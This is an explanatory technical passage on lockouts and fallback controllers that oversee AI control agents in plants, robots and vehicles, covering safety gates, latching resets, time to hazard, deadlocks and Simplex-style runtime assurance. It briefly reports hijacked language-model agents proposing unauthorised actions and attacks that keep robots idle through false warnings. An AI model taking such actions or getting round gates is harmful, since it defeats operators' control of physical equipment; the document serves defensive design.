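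The two designs differ on whether a stop should have conditions. A condition can block an urgently needed stop, for instance if a faulty sensor reports that the robot is already stationary. Without conditions, anyone who can mislead the agent can keep the machine idle. Chepuri and Srivastava list this as an attack, in which repeated false warnings keep a robot stopped without creating an unsafe state. The best compromise is probably to let a plain stop through unconditionally and attach conditions to anything that involves movement, including a return to a safe position. Unnecessary stops would then show up as stalls, which operators can count and investigate. In XAIR's stricter release mode, operators would need a separate log for this, because stops don't appear in its record of released commands.

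Chepuri and Srivastava's experiments concern hijacked missions, so they provide little evidence of how well the emergency actions work. In 240 attack trials, the language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against a simple implementation error, which is to let the robot's controller accept commands straight from the model if the gate's software crashes. The gate has to be a mandatory part of the path to the motors, so that a crash blocks ordinary commands.

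### The Princess Marijke lock

The Princess Marijke lock complex in the Netherlands provides a precise example of an equipment lockout. It lies between the Rhine and the Amsterdam-Rijnkanaal, a canal that leads to the port of Amsterdam, and has two locks and a movable flood barrier. The barrier normally stands open and ships sail through. When the Rhine is high, the barrier closes to protect the land behind it, and ships use the locks.

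*A formal specification of the desired software behaviour of the Princess Marijke* (Groote and Volk, 2025) describes a controller for the complex in 374 lines of a formal language, including what happens when sensors and lights fail. Groote and Volk checked 53 requirements by computer on the model, which has about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ possible states. The slowest check took 31 hours. The model is based mainly on public documents, so the real installation may behave differently.

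Each lock has four gates and four paddles, which are small openings that let water in or out to equalise the levels. When the operator activates a lock's emergency mode, the controller does the following:

1. It sends an emergency stop to all four gates and all four paddles.
2. It sets the lights for ships leaving the lock to red.
3. It sets the lights for ships entering to red as well, leaving any that already show double red as they are.
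4. It records that the lock is in an emergency.

The record in step 4 is the latch. While it is set, the controller ignores every command to open or close that lock's gates and paddles. An ordinary stop command for a pair of gates also halts them and turns the nearby lights red, but it doesn't set the latch, so the operator can move the gates again with the next command.

Clearing the emergency only deletes the record, so no gate moves and no light changes. A gate that stopped halfway stays there until the operator sends a new command, which the controller checks as usual. For example, the controller opens a pair of gates only if the water on both sides is level, the gates and paddles at the other end are closed, and the lights are not green.

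The emergency command stops the motors, so if a paddle is half open when the operator activates the emergency, water can keep flowing through it. The operator cannot close the paddle without first clearing the emergency. An emergency stop also freezes the flood barrier wherever it is. The stakes are much higher there, because an open barrier offers no protection if the Rhine is rising.

Groote and Volk handle this by requiring only a few steps to clear the emergency and close the barrier. The operator must always be able to close it by setting its lights to red, clearing the emergency and giving the command to close. The controller checks that it has sent the command to turn the lights red, but not that they turned red. If it waited for confirmation, one broken bulb could keep the barrier open during a flood. Opening the barrier is less urgent, so the controller requires every light to show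 red first.

Groote and Volk's model of this small system allows the operator to turn the lights back to green during an emergency, because an earlier model of the same complex did. They find this unnatural, but when they asked experts whether it should be possible, the experts said only that the question was interesting and relevant. More seriously, the controller in the earlier model could start the barrier's motors in emergency mode. Its designers had generated it automatically from a list of requirements, and the list omitted the rule that the barrier must not move in an emergency. Their simulations had not revealed the problem before Groote and Volk pointed it out.

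### Latching and reset

A latched lockout stays in force after its cause has gone. For emergency stops, ISO requires the reset to be an intentional human action, and the reset must not start the machine, which takes a separate command. The lock controller separates reset and restart in the same way, and a lockout of an agent should too. A reset should allow the agent to make new proposals but should not execute any that were waiting.

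Old proposals are particularly dangerous after a reset because the plant may look normal again. D'Agati and colleagues tested a similar case with a simulated conveyor controller. An operator paused the line and resumed it shortly afterwards, while an earlier command was still in transit. In one set of 1,000 trials, checking only whether the line was running let 285 commands through after the interruption. A second method, which let none through, gave the line's state a version number that went up with every change, and the controller rejected any command based on an older number.

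A lockout could use the same method by increasing a counter at each lockout and each reset, so that anything the agent decided on beforehand is out of date. The counter must track only the lockout. When D'Agati and colleagues used a single version number for everything in a controller with three rapidly changing variables, the controller rejected between 37% and 100% of valid commands, depending on how fast the variables changed. It rejected none when the number covered only the state of the line.

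The agent should never be able to reset itself, since it would be judging its own fitness to return. Who can reset it depends on what the lockout cut off. A central operator can reasonably restore an agent's permissions remotely after reviewing the rejected proposals and the state of the process. Restoring power to a machine usually requires someone who can see that nobody is inside it. XAIR lets the plant's operators require a person to be present for every reset, and only someone with an operator's credentials can change that rule.

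The person doing the reset also has to look for the cause. For example, some machines have a pull rope along their length that triggers the emergency stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), an earlier edition of ISO 13850, recommends that the whole rope be visible from the place where people reset it. If it isn't, the instructions should tell them to inspect its full length and find out why it was pulled before they reset it. Similarly, an operator resetting an agent should establish whether the agent, the gate or a sensor was at fault, confirm that the process has moved well away from its limits, and check which setpoints are in force. A useful final test is to let the agent make proposals for a while without executing them and see whether the gate would accept them.

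An automatic reset skips this investigation, and if the cause is still there, control can switch repeatedly between the agent and the fallback controller. Suppose a lockout used the limits of the acetone plant's high-temperature interlock, so that the agent lost control at 348 kelvin and regained it below 345. If the agent's faulty decisions heat the reactor by 1 degree a minute and the fallback controller cools it by half a degree a minute, the temperature takes three minutes to rise and six to fall. The agent is then locked out every nine minutes, or 160 times a day. Lowering the reset temperature to 338 kelvin reduces this to 48 times a day, but the agent still makes the same mistake each time it regains control. Each switch may also move the valves abruptly.

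Reclosers deal with this by limiting the number of automatic attempts, and an agent's lockout could do the same. It might allow one automatic reset after a minimum waiting time and require a human to reset it after a second lockout within the same hour. The reset rule should also depend on the cause of the lockout. If the agent lost its network connection, restoring control automatically once the connection has been stable for several minutes carries little risk. If the gate repeatedly predicted harm, waiting gives the agent no new reason to behave differently. At a site with no crew, a manual reset may take hours or days to arrange, and the equipment has to function without the agent until then.

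## When is holding the current state unsafe?

A hold is safe only if someone can step in before the process reaches a dangerous limit. In other words, the time to hazard has to be longer than everything that must happen first:

time to hazard > waiting + deciding + acting + plant response

Time is measured from the lockout, assuming the actuators are frozen. Waiting lasts until an operator looks at the problem. Deciding covers working out what is wrong and what to do, and acting may mean clicking on a screen or sending a colleague to turn a valve by hand. The plant response is the time it takes for the equipment to move and the process to turn around. If the lockout leaves the ordinary controllers running, the same condition applies, but the estimated time to hazard has to account for what those controllers will do.

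### Process safety time

Process engineers have a close equivalent. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines that term as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple formula:

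process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

They require the operator to detect, understand, decide and act within that time, which is nearly the hold condition.

Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a column that separates xylene from other hydrocarbons to see how long an operator would have to respond. In the first, they cut off the refrigerant to a condenser and timed how long the gas leaving a compressor took to heat up from its alarm at 80°C to its limit at 120°C. In the second, they blocked the vapour outlet and followed the column pressure from its trip point to the design limit. In the third, a loss of feed combined with a faulty level sensor drained the bottom of the column. All three left the operator well under the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as the minimum response time for safety alarms. Akintoye and Harrow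 concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection in any of them. A lockout that froze the valves and called an operator would have the same weakness.

Some sites allow a shorter time. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) describes a company that gives operators 10 minutes to stop a tank from overfilling, based on timed emergency exercises. In one of its tanks the level can rise by 2.43 metres an hour, or about 0.4 metres in 10 minutes, so the final alarm sounds 0.4 metres below the overfill level. An operator called after a lockout may need longer than one drilled in a single well-practised action, because the fault may be one that nobody has rehearsed. The guidance warns against assuming that the right response is obvious, and says designers should consider inexperienced operators and experienced ones who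 have never seen the alarm before.

Even when there is enough time, the guidance requires designers to assume at least a 1 in 10 chance that an ordinary alarm or the response to it will fail. They can assume a lower chance only if the whole arrangement, including the human part, meets the stricter standard for safety systems.

The plant's response can also slow as equipment ages. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, recommends leaving enough margin for the safety function to still be fast enough at the end of its service life. He is more concerned about thermometer sleeves and valves exposed to fouling, since deposits can slow both.

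### A tank with 20 minutes to spare

A tank with a floor area of 10 square metres holds liquid to a depth of 3 metres and overflows at 4. Liquid flows in at 0.6 cubic metres a minute and normally flows out at the same rate, but a partial blockage cuts the outflow to 0.1. The tank now gains 0.5 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises by 0.05 metres a minute and the tank overflows in 20 minutes.

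Suppose the control agent responds with four proposals, each taking 2 minutes to prepare and check, and the safety gate rejects them all. The lockout begins after 8 minutes, when the level is 3.4 metres. The hold keeps the inlet valve where it is, and the operator has 12 minutes to act.

Even if the operator takes 6 minutes on average to respond, some responses will be too slow for the hold to be safe. One simple model is an exponential distribution, in which half the responses take less than about 4 minutes and a few take very long. The chance that a response takes longer than *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/6). For 12 minutes this is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, so roughly one lockout in seven ends in a spill. If the inlet valve takes a minute to close, the operator has only 11 minutes and the chance of a spill rises to 16%.

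The exponential model is only an assumption. If operators always took exactly 6 minutes, they would never be late. Designers therefore need to know the spread of response times as well as the average, especially the slowest few percent. Under the exponential model, holding would have to remain safe for nearly 28 minutes to reduce the chance of a late response to 1%.

PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refinery trade magazine, distinguishes process safety time, which starts at the initiating failure, from the time available to a safety function, which starts only when the process reaches the trip point. If the example tank had an alarm at 3.5 metres, its process safety time would be 20 minutes, but an operator who relied on the alarm would have 10. Similarly, any time the agent uses before a lockout reduces the time left to respond.

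Designers can give the operator more time by changing the plant's normal state. To leave the operator 20 minutes after four rejected proposals, the tank would need 28 minutes before overflow, so it would have to run at 2.6 metres instead of 3. Designers could instead lock the agent out at the first rejection. Neither option leaves a margin for a second fault. If the outlet blocked completely, a tank running at 3 metres would overflow in under 17 minutes.

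### Closing the inlet moves the problem

Closing the inlet when the lockout begins, instead of holding the current state, lets the level fall slowly and prevents the tank from overflowing. However, the liquid that would have entered the tank must then go elsewhere.

Suppose it comes from a smaller vessel upstream, which receives a steady 0.6 cubic metres a minute and has room for another 2 cubic metres. If its outlet is shut, that vessel overflows in 3.3 minutes. The table compares three settings of the valve between the two vessels, using the same exponential model for the operator.

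| Flow into the tank after the lockout | Tank overflows after | Upstream vessel overflows after | Chance that the operator is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 0.6 m³/min | 12 minutes | Never | 13.5% |
| Close the valve | Never | 3.3 minutes | 57% |
| Reduce to 0.475 m³/min | 16 minutes | 16 minutes | 7% |

Closing the valve protects the tank but makes the plant as a whole considerably less safe. The third setting fills both vessels at the same moment, which delays the first spill as long as any setting can. Together the vessels have 8 cubic metres of room and gain 0.5 cubic metres a minute, so that delay is at most 16 minutes. Delaying a spill further requires reducing the supply to the upstream vessel or clearing the outlet. In the table, both spills count as equally bad. If the upstream vessel contained something flammable and the tank contained water, the plain hold might be the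 best of the three.

At terminals that receive fuel from ships and pipelines, a valve that closes automatically to prevent a tank from overfilling can send a pressure surge back through the pipework. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive says that designers should prevent such surges, particularly in the flexible pipes between ship and shore. It expects the ship to have its own protection against a sudden loss of flow and makes the terminal owner responsible for telling the shipping company that the valve may close at any time. Hans Westerlind, a manager at a company that sells tank gauges, wrote in Hazardous Cargo Bulletin in 2014 that closing a valve too fast can rupture the hoses at the jetty, and that a spill into the water is generally more serious than one inside the terminal.

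The designer of one unit's lockout therefore has to consider what the neighbouring units will do. This is harder when one agent controls several units, because losing the agent may freeze valves in place or close them across the plant at the same moment.

### A process that speeds up

The level in the tank rises at a constant rate, but some processes drift faster the further they have drifted. A reactor that produces heat can behave this way, because a warmer reaction runs faster and releases more heat.

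A simple model is

d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x* per minute

where *x* is the distance from the balance point, for instance in degrees, and the dangerous limit is *x* = 8. With the actuators frozen, *x* grows by a factor of e every 10 minutes, so the time to hazard is 10 × ln(8/*x*), where *x* is the value at the lockout.

| *x* at the lockout | Time to hazard | Estimate from the current rate | Chance that the operator is too late |
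|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 minutes | 70 minutes | 3% |
| 2 | 13.9 minutes | 30 minutes | 10% |
| 4 | 6.9 minutes | 10 minutes | 31% |

A late lockout leaves much less time. At *x* = 4, the process is less than halfway from 1 to the limit, but two-thirds of its 20.8 minutes have passed. An agent that started its four 2-minute proposals at that point would still be revising when the process reached the limit.

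The third column gives the time estimated by dividing the remaining distance by the current rate of change. This estimate is right for the tank, but here it is 70 minutes when the true figure is about 21. The error is largest early on, when the process looks calm. Akintoye and Harrow avoided this error by checking their first estimates against a dynamic simulation of the column, which captured the changing rates.

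The deadline for acting comes before the process reaches its limit. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance measures the time for an alarm response up to the "point of no return", after which the available action can no longer prevent the accident. A reactor passes this point when the strongest available cooling can no longer keep up with the heat. It has then left what control engineers call the recoverable set, the states from which the available controls can still prevent the accident.

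A fixed number of rejections is a poor trigger for a lockout in a process like this, because four rejected proposals that are tolerable at *x* = 1 would be disastrous at *x* = 4. A trigger based on the predicted time remaining would lock the agent out sooner as the process drifted.

### Four kinds of behaviour under a hold

Control engineers classify processes by switching a controller to manual, changing its output by a fixed step, and watching the response without adjusting the output again. McMillan's *How to improve automation by understanding self regulating process dynamics* describes three types of response: self-regulating, integrating and runaway. A controller in manual keeps its output constant, as a hold does, so the test shows how the process would behave after a lockout. However, the test leaves out disturbances, and a lockout often happens during one.

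For a fallback protocol it helps to use plainer names and add a fourth group, for systems that need continuous action.

| Behaviour under a hold | Examples | What decides whether the hold is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-settling | A heated tank with a steady flow through it | Where the process settles |
| Accumulating | Liquid level, gas pressure | The room left and the rate of filling or emptying |
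| Unstable | A reactor that speeds up as it warms | How far the process has drifted at the lockout |
| Needs continuous action | A balancing robot, an aircraft in flight, cooling for spent nuclear fuel | Whether the action continues |

Holding works best for processes that settle on their own, but they can settle beyond a safe limit. For example, a tank with a limit of 80°C might be at 60°C when a disturbance starts to heat it. If the tank will settle at 75°C, it stays within its limit however long the operator takes to respond. If it will settle at 90°C and covers about two-thirds of the remaining distance every 20 minutes, it passes 80°C after about 22 minutes.

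An accumulating process has no resting point. Robbins's chapter on this kind of test gives the example of a distillation column's drum, like the one in the acetone plant, which will eventually overflow or run empty unless someone intervenes. Control Global's *PID Options and Solutions* puts level and gas pressure in this group, along with temperature in many batch processes. It also recommends treating very slow self-settling processes as if they accumulated. That rule is sensible for a hold too, because an operator who has 20 minutes to act cannot wait for a process that will not settle until tomorrow.

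Holding is least safe for unstable processes. The same article lists reactors that produce a lot of heat, growing cell cultures and some compressors in surge, a violent oscillation of the flow. The textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* warns that if the controller of such a process stays in manual, the measurement keeps moving until it reaches a physical and "possibly disastrous" limit. Engineers rarely run the manual test on these processes for that reason, according to an article from ISA, the International Society of Automation, which also calls manual control of them extremely difficult. The process goes out of control quickly during a hold, and even an operator who arrives in time may be unable to steady it by hand. A fallback for such a process should therefore keep an automatic controller running and ask the operator to make decisions, such as whether to shut down, rather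 than to move valves.

The fourth group overlaps with the third. Instrumentation Tools' *Runaway processes* uses a stick balanced on a motorised cart as its example of an unstable process, and a balancing robot is unstable in much the same way. If the cart is stationary, a metre-tall stick leaning by one degree will fall much of the way to the floor in under two seconds, so no operator could respond in time. The robot has to keep balancing until it has lowered itself into a position where it can rest.

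Other systems in this group fail more slowly but still have no safe way to stop. An aircraft with frozen controls may fly straight for a while, but it still has to land. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so cooling has to continue after a shutdown. Holding a cooling pump's motor at its last speed may therefore be right, and cutting its power would be dangerous. However, a balancing robot that repeats its last motor command will almost certainly tip over.

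One plant can contain all four kinds, and a piece of equipment can change from one kind to another. A reactor may settle by itself when cool and run away when hot. Designers therefore have to classify each unit separately for each operating mode, and accept a hold only in the modes where it meets the time condition.

### Stalls and deadlocks

Many holds lead to a stall that costs the owner only lost output. *LoopSkill* (2026) reports such a case in coding agents. After an agent sent a message, the system kept a permanent record so that the agent could not send it twice. In three failed runs, the agent could not get a clear acknowledgement that the message had arrived. It was not allowed to resend, and it stayed in that recovery state until its repair budget ran out.

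Nothing dangerous was approaching in those runs, so their time to hazard was effectively infinite and the harm was three failed tasks. Not knowing whether a physical command arrived could be more serious. If an agent asks for 10% more cooling and loses the connection before it gets a reply, resending the request might add 20% in total, while staying silent might add nothing. *LoopSkill* recommends that the surrounding software check the message's status and return one of four answers: it arrived, it is missing and safe to send, it is a duplicate, or its status is unknown and the agent must pause. For equipment, commands that state a final position ("open to 50%") avoid much of this problem, because sending them twice does no harm.

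The most troublesome cause of a stall is a deadlock, in which the gate refuses every available action. The process keeps running, so refusing everything amounts to choosing to hold without anyone having checked that holding is safe.

A gate that uses a fixed risk limit can easily deadlock. Suppose a vehicle can continue, slow down or stop, with estimated crash risks of 40%, 12% and 10%. A gate that rejects anything above 5% rejects all three. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a gate that avoids this by using a relative threshold, which always leaves at least one action open. With a threshold of 1.5 times the lowest risk, the gate in the example would let the vehicle slow down or stop. Both are still dangerous, so the system should call for help while it takes the safer one.

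The predictive gate in Vyas and Mercangöz's acetone plant could have the same problem. If the plant is already going to cross a limit within the simulated 30 minutes, the gate's rule, applied literally, would also reject an action that only delayed the crossing by 10 minutes, even though the operator might need that time. An exception for actions that improve on doing nothing would fix this.

Another remedy is to decide in advance what happens when no action passes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) includes this in its definition of a gate, which marks each action in each situation as safe or unsafe. The agent chooses among the safe actions, and if there are none, a default policy takes over. The definition does not specify that policy, and a designer who chose a hold just because it is easiest to program would bring back the original problem.

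Some gates, usually called safety filters, can stall a system without rejecting anything. They change each command just enough to keep the system within its limits. If a robot's goal lies straight behind a wall, the agent keeps commanding it forward and the filter keeps reducing that command to zero, so the robot stands at the wall indefinitely. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that such a system can come to rest at the edge of the safe region and never reach its goal. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), every safety filter that does not look ahead has this limitation, and the usual solution is a separate navigation layer that plans a route around the obstacle.

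A rejection counter would stay at zero the whole time, so a protocol that uses a safety filter needs a second trigger based on progress. *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a method for controlling several robots at once, defines a robot as deadlocked if it is away from its goal and its commanded input has stayed at zero for longer than a set time. A plant could use a similar test, such as whether product flow has stayed at zero for 10 minutes with no planned stop.

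### When a stopped car is still in danger

Stopping seems the natural safe state for a road vehicle, and the standards come close to treating it as one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the industry standard SAE J3016, which defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or the driving system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to this condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

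"Minimal" risk means only the lowest risk among the options available at the time. If every option is dangerous, even the least dangerous may carry more risk than anyone would accept. That option would fail Stolte and colleagues' test for a safe state, so Brettin and colleagues do not call the stopped condition "safe".

Their main concern is a vehicle under remote control. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site that its software cannot handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can no longer steer and the software is in surroundings it was not designed for, so neither can reliably bring the car to a good stopping place. The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle following behind. They varied how hard the car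 braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the fallback unsafe under their assumptions. A British standard for remotely operated vehicles, BSI Flex 1886, similarly describes a straight-line stop as unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

An automated car can still be in danger after it has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine what a remote operator should do with a stationary car. They compiled nearly 30 possible reasons for a stop, from flash ice to a passenger grabbing the controls, and worked through five of them in sessions with up to eight specialists. A car in a motorway lane should usually move to the hard shoulder if it can. But the connection may fail during the move, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have started to go around the car may not expect it to pull away. Stopping on the shoulder usually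 carries the least risk, but it can also become less safe as the traffic changes. In some cases, both staying put and moving are unacceptable.

A stopped car has no fixed time to hazard, because another vehicle could hit it in the first minute or never, but the total risk grows with the wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a car in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each minute, and that moving it to the shoulder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. If the shoulder itself is nearly risk-free, moving is better once the expected wait exceeds 10 minutes. If a recovery crew is two minutes away, staying is better. Kröger and Brettin give no such figures, and their ranking of the options is explicitly illustrative, so their paper shows that the dilemma exists but not how often it occurs.

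Regulations give operators little guidance on what to do after an automated vehicle stops. The European rules let the vehicle leave its stopped position once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed procedure for what follows, and nothing about removing a car whose fault persists. They also warn that a shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. Even if each car's stop is reasonable, together the cars could block the road, much as closing one inlet can flood the vessel upstream.

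Both papers, preprints that Brettin co-wrote, conclude that vehicles should drive only where they can also stop acceptably. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position, even if the software could drive there well. Brettin and colleagues would restrict remote driving in the same way, and they propose a dedicated onboard system that can bring the car to an adequate stop without the operator, the connection or the main driving software.

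## What can take over instead of a hold?

A lockout can pass control to a fallback controller that keeps acting until an operator is ready, rather than freezing the equipment. Many such designs build on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Simplex lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify by pairing it with a simpler, fully verifiable one.

### How Simplex works

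The architecture has three parts. An advanced controller, which is the control agent in a tiered fallback protocol, does the job and can be as complicated as its designers like. A fallback controller only has to keep the system within its safety limits. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the actuators.

The decision module has to switch well before the system reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

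The module therefore relies on the recoverable set, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines for a particular fallback controller. Every state in the set is within the safety limits, and if the fallback takes over in any of them, the system stays in the set. A more capable fallback has a larger recoverable set, so the agent can keep control for longer.

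Take the tank that overflows at 4 metres. Suppose the agent controls the inlet valve, and the level can rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute, with the inlet fully open and the outlet blocked. The fallback is a simple level controller that closes the inlet when the level is too high, and a spare vessel takes the liquid that can't enter. The valve needs 2 minutes to close, and the inflow falls steadily during that time, so the level rises by another 0.1 metres at most. The fallback can therefore prevent an overflow from any level up to 3.9 metres. (A level of 3.95 metres is also recoverable if the valve is already nearly shut, so the full set depends on the valve position too.)

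The decision module checks the level once a minute. Mehmood and colleagues shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move between two checks, which is 0.1 metres here. At each check, the module does one of three things:

1. If the agent is in control and the level is 3.8 metres or less, the module lets the agent keep control.
2. If the agent is in control and the level is above 3.8 metres, the module switches to the fallback.
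3. If the fallback is in control, the module gives control back only when the level is below 3.4 metres.

The gap between 3.8 and 3.4 metres prevents rapid switching, because even the worst agent would need 4 minutes to fill it. If the outlet is still completely blocked, the level never falls to 3.4 metres and the agent stays locked out.

The tank cannot overflow under these rules. While the agent is in control, the level was at most 3.8 metres at the last check, so it cannot pass 3.9 before the next one. The fallback therefore always takes over at 3.9 metres or less, and the level never rises above 4 metres. This holds whatever the agent does, even if it tries to open the inlet fully every minute.

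Simplex switches controllers based on the state of the process, not the number of rejections, so it can act while the agent is still revising its proposal. A protocol that counts rejections therefore also needs to check the process state in parallel. The agent is then locked out when it exhausts its retry budget or when the state check triggers, whichever happens first.

### Where the guarantee breaks

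The tank's guarantee depends on the valve closing in 2 minutes. If deposits slow it to 4 minutes, the level can rise by 0.2 metres while it closes and reach 4.1 metres. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds once the real system differs significantly from the model. One remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model. Allowing for a 4-minute valve would lower the switch to 3.7 metres, so the agent would lose control sooner.

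With a simplified model, the switch can also come too late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Their decision module predicted where the main controller's command would take the robot. If no fallback could recover the robot from there, the module switched to a fallback instead of carrying out the command. The researchers then injected faults into the main controller.

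Looking ahead by one control step of 0.05 seconds was enough in all 4,000 runs of simulations that used the same simplified equations as the safety calculation, but it was not enough on the physical robot. The table shows the combined results for three circular tracks and three fallback settings.

| Look-ahead | Fallback interventions | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
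| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. A longer look-ahead compensates by switching earlier, but the proof doesn't cover the 0.75-second figure, which comes from testing. Wet pavement or a heavier load might require a longer one.

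A faulty sensor can disable both the decision module and the fallback. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 3.5 metres, the module never switches to the fallback, and even if it did, the stuck reading wouldn't trigger the fallback to close the inlet. The acetone plant's interlocks avoid this problem only because they are simulated.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a self-driving car in which the main software and a simpler backup both look for obstacles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The paper assumes that no sensor fails, but it does examine faults in shared software. If both detectors depend on the same earlier processing step, one fault there can make both miss an obstacle, so the backup must not use that step's output. The backup can use the main software's estimate of where the lanes are, because the paper models finding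 lanes and finding obstacles as independent tasks.

### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Proving in advance that a fallback works throughout a region is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. In their version, the fallback controller can be unverified or even wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans while the system is running:

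1. The agent proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the agent's command and ends in a condition where the system can remain.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the outcome is uncertain, it calculates every state the system could reach.
4. If all of those states are within the limits, the module stores the sequence in place of the old one and executes the first command.
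5. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the sequence it already has.

Suppose a self-driving car has a stored plan to slow down, steer to the side of the road and stop. The agent proposes to accelerate. From the higher speed, the fallback controller can't find a way to stop before a parked lorry, so the module rejects the new sequence and the car slows down. If the agent then proposes a gentler command and the resulting plan passes the module's check, the agent regains control.

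The car stays safe because it always has a checked plan, and the module replaces that plan only with another checked one. This requires a checked plan at the start and an accurate model throughout. A module that rejected everything would also meet this definition of safety, so the paper includes a second proof that the agent keeps full control if its commands are all recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components will usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which leads to some needless switches.

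The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle without colliding. Two of them collided when neural networks flew them directly. With the stored plans, a group of 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

The last command in a plan must be safe to repeat forever, which is difficult outside a simulation. For fast aircraft that can't stop, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in separate circles until a human can intervene, but that works only while the fuel lasts. Similarly, a reactor may be safe with its feed closed and its cooling fully open, but only until the cooling water runs out. A stored plan for a plant should therefore have an expiry time that the operator can see.

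Black-box Simplex could also control the equipment during the first tier of a fallback protocol. While the agent revised its proposal, the equipment would follow the stored plan instead of continuing with an old command. But the architecture returns control to the agent as soon as one proposal passes and doesn't count rejections, so the designer would have to add the lockout and its reset.

### Several fallbacks and fewer needless stops

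A faster fallback may work in fewer situations, so Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two path followers as fallbacks, with desired speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres a second. They calculated in advance which states each could recover from on bends of different sharpness. The main controller keeps control as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted state. After a fallback takes over, the module can switch from the slower one to the faster one once that is safe.

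Combining the two fallbacks brought modest gains in simulation. The main controller could drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before losing control, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each fallback worked alone. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the slow fallback and 2.3 seconds for the fast one.

With a look-ahead of half a second, the physical robot breached the limit three times when it had both fallbacks and never when it had only one. All three breaches occurred when the module switched directly to the faster fallback. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the pair then supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three runs are too few to show how often the arrangement would fail.

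Bansal and colleagues tackle needless stops by letting the backup use the main software's lane estimates. In an earlier version of their design, the backup's only response to an obstacle the main software had missed was to stop the car. It didn't know where the lanes were, so it also stopped for objects the car would have passed safely. In simulation with an undetected obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished 1 of 10 runs without the lane estimates and 7 of 10 with them, because the backup often just released the throttle. There were no collisions in either case.

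Because the new version uses extra information, it is riskier than the old one if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, though no riskier than having no backup. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither version guarantees safety in that case. The simulations had no moving traffic, and the safety proof covers only stationary obstacles.

The design can also report to the main software which constraint it has violated and let it try again once before the backup stops the car. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way. The retry helped only when the planner changed lanes before the car reached the zone where the backup brakes.

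### Three published ladders

Simplex determines which controller is in charge, but a designer must still choose what the fallback does and when to involve a human. Three of the proposals introduced earlier use a ladder of steps for this. The two robot ladders are sequences of actions, while the city ladder sets out who may suspend the automation and for how long.

| Step | Mobile robots | Service robots | City systems |
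|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brake to a stop | Secure held objects | An operator pauses the automation for up to 4 hours |
| 2 | Reverse to the last position with an acceptable move | Announce status | A municipal controller pauses it for up to 72 hours |
| 3 | Search a larger set of plans | Withdraw to a safe position | A civic board suspends it for up to 30 days |
| 4 | Ask a human to drive | Notify the responsible person | |
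| 5 | | Wait | |

The mobile-robot ladder comes from *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, which assumes that braking is always available. The safety gate is meant to ensure this by accepting an action only if the robot can still stop safely afterwards. The stored plan in black-box Simplex follows the same principle. The human comes last because the robot can attempt the first three steps alone, without a network connection.

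The check can still miss a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the gate has approved a move. Reversing is safe only if the space behind the robot is still empty.

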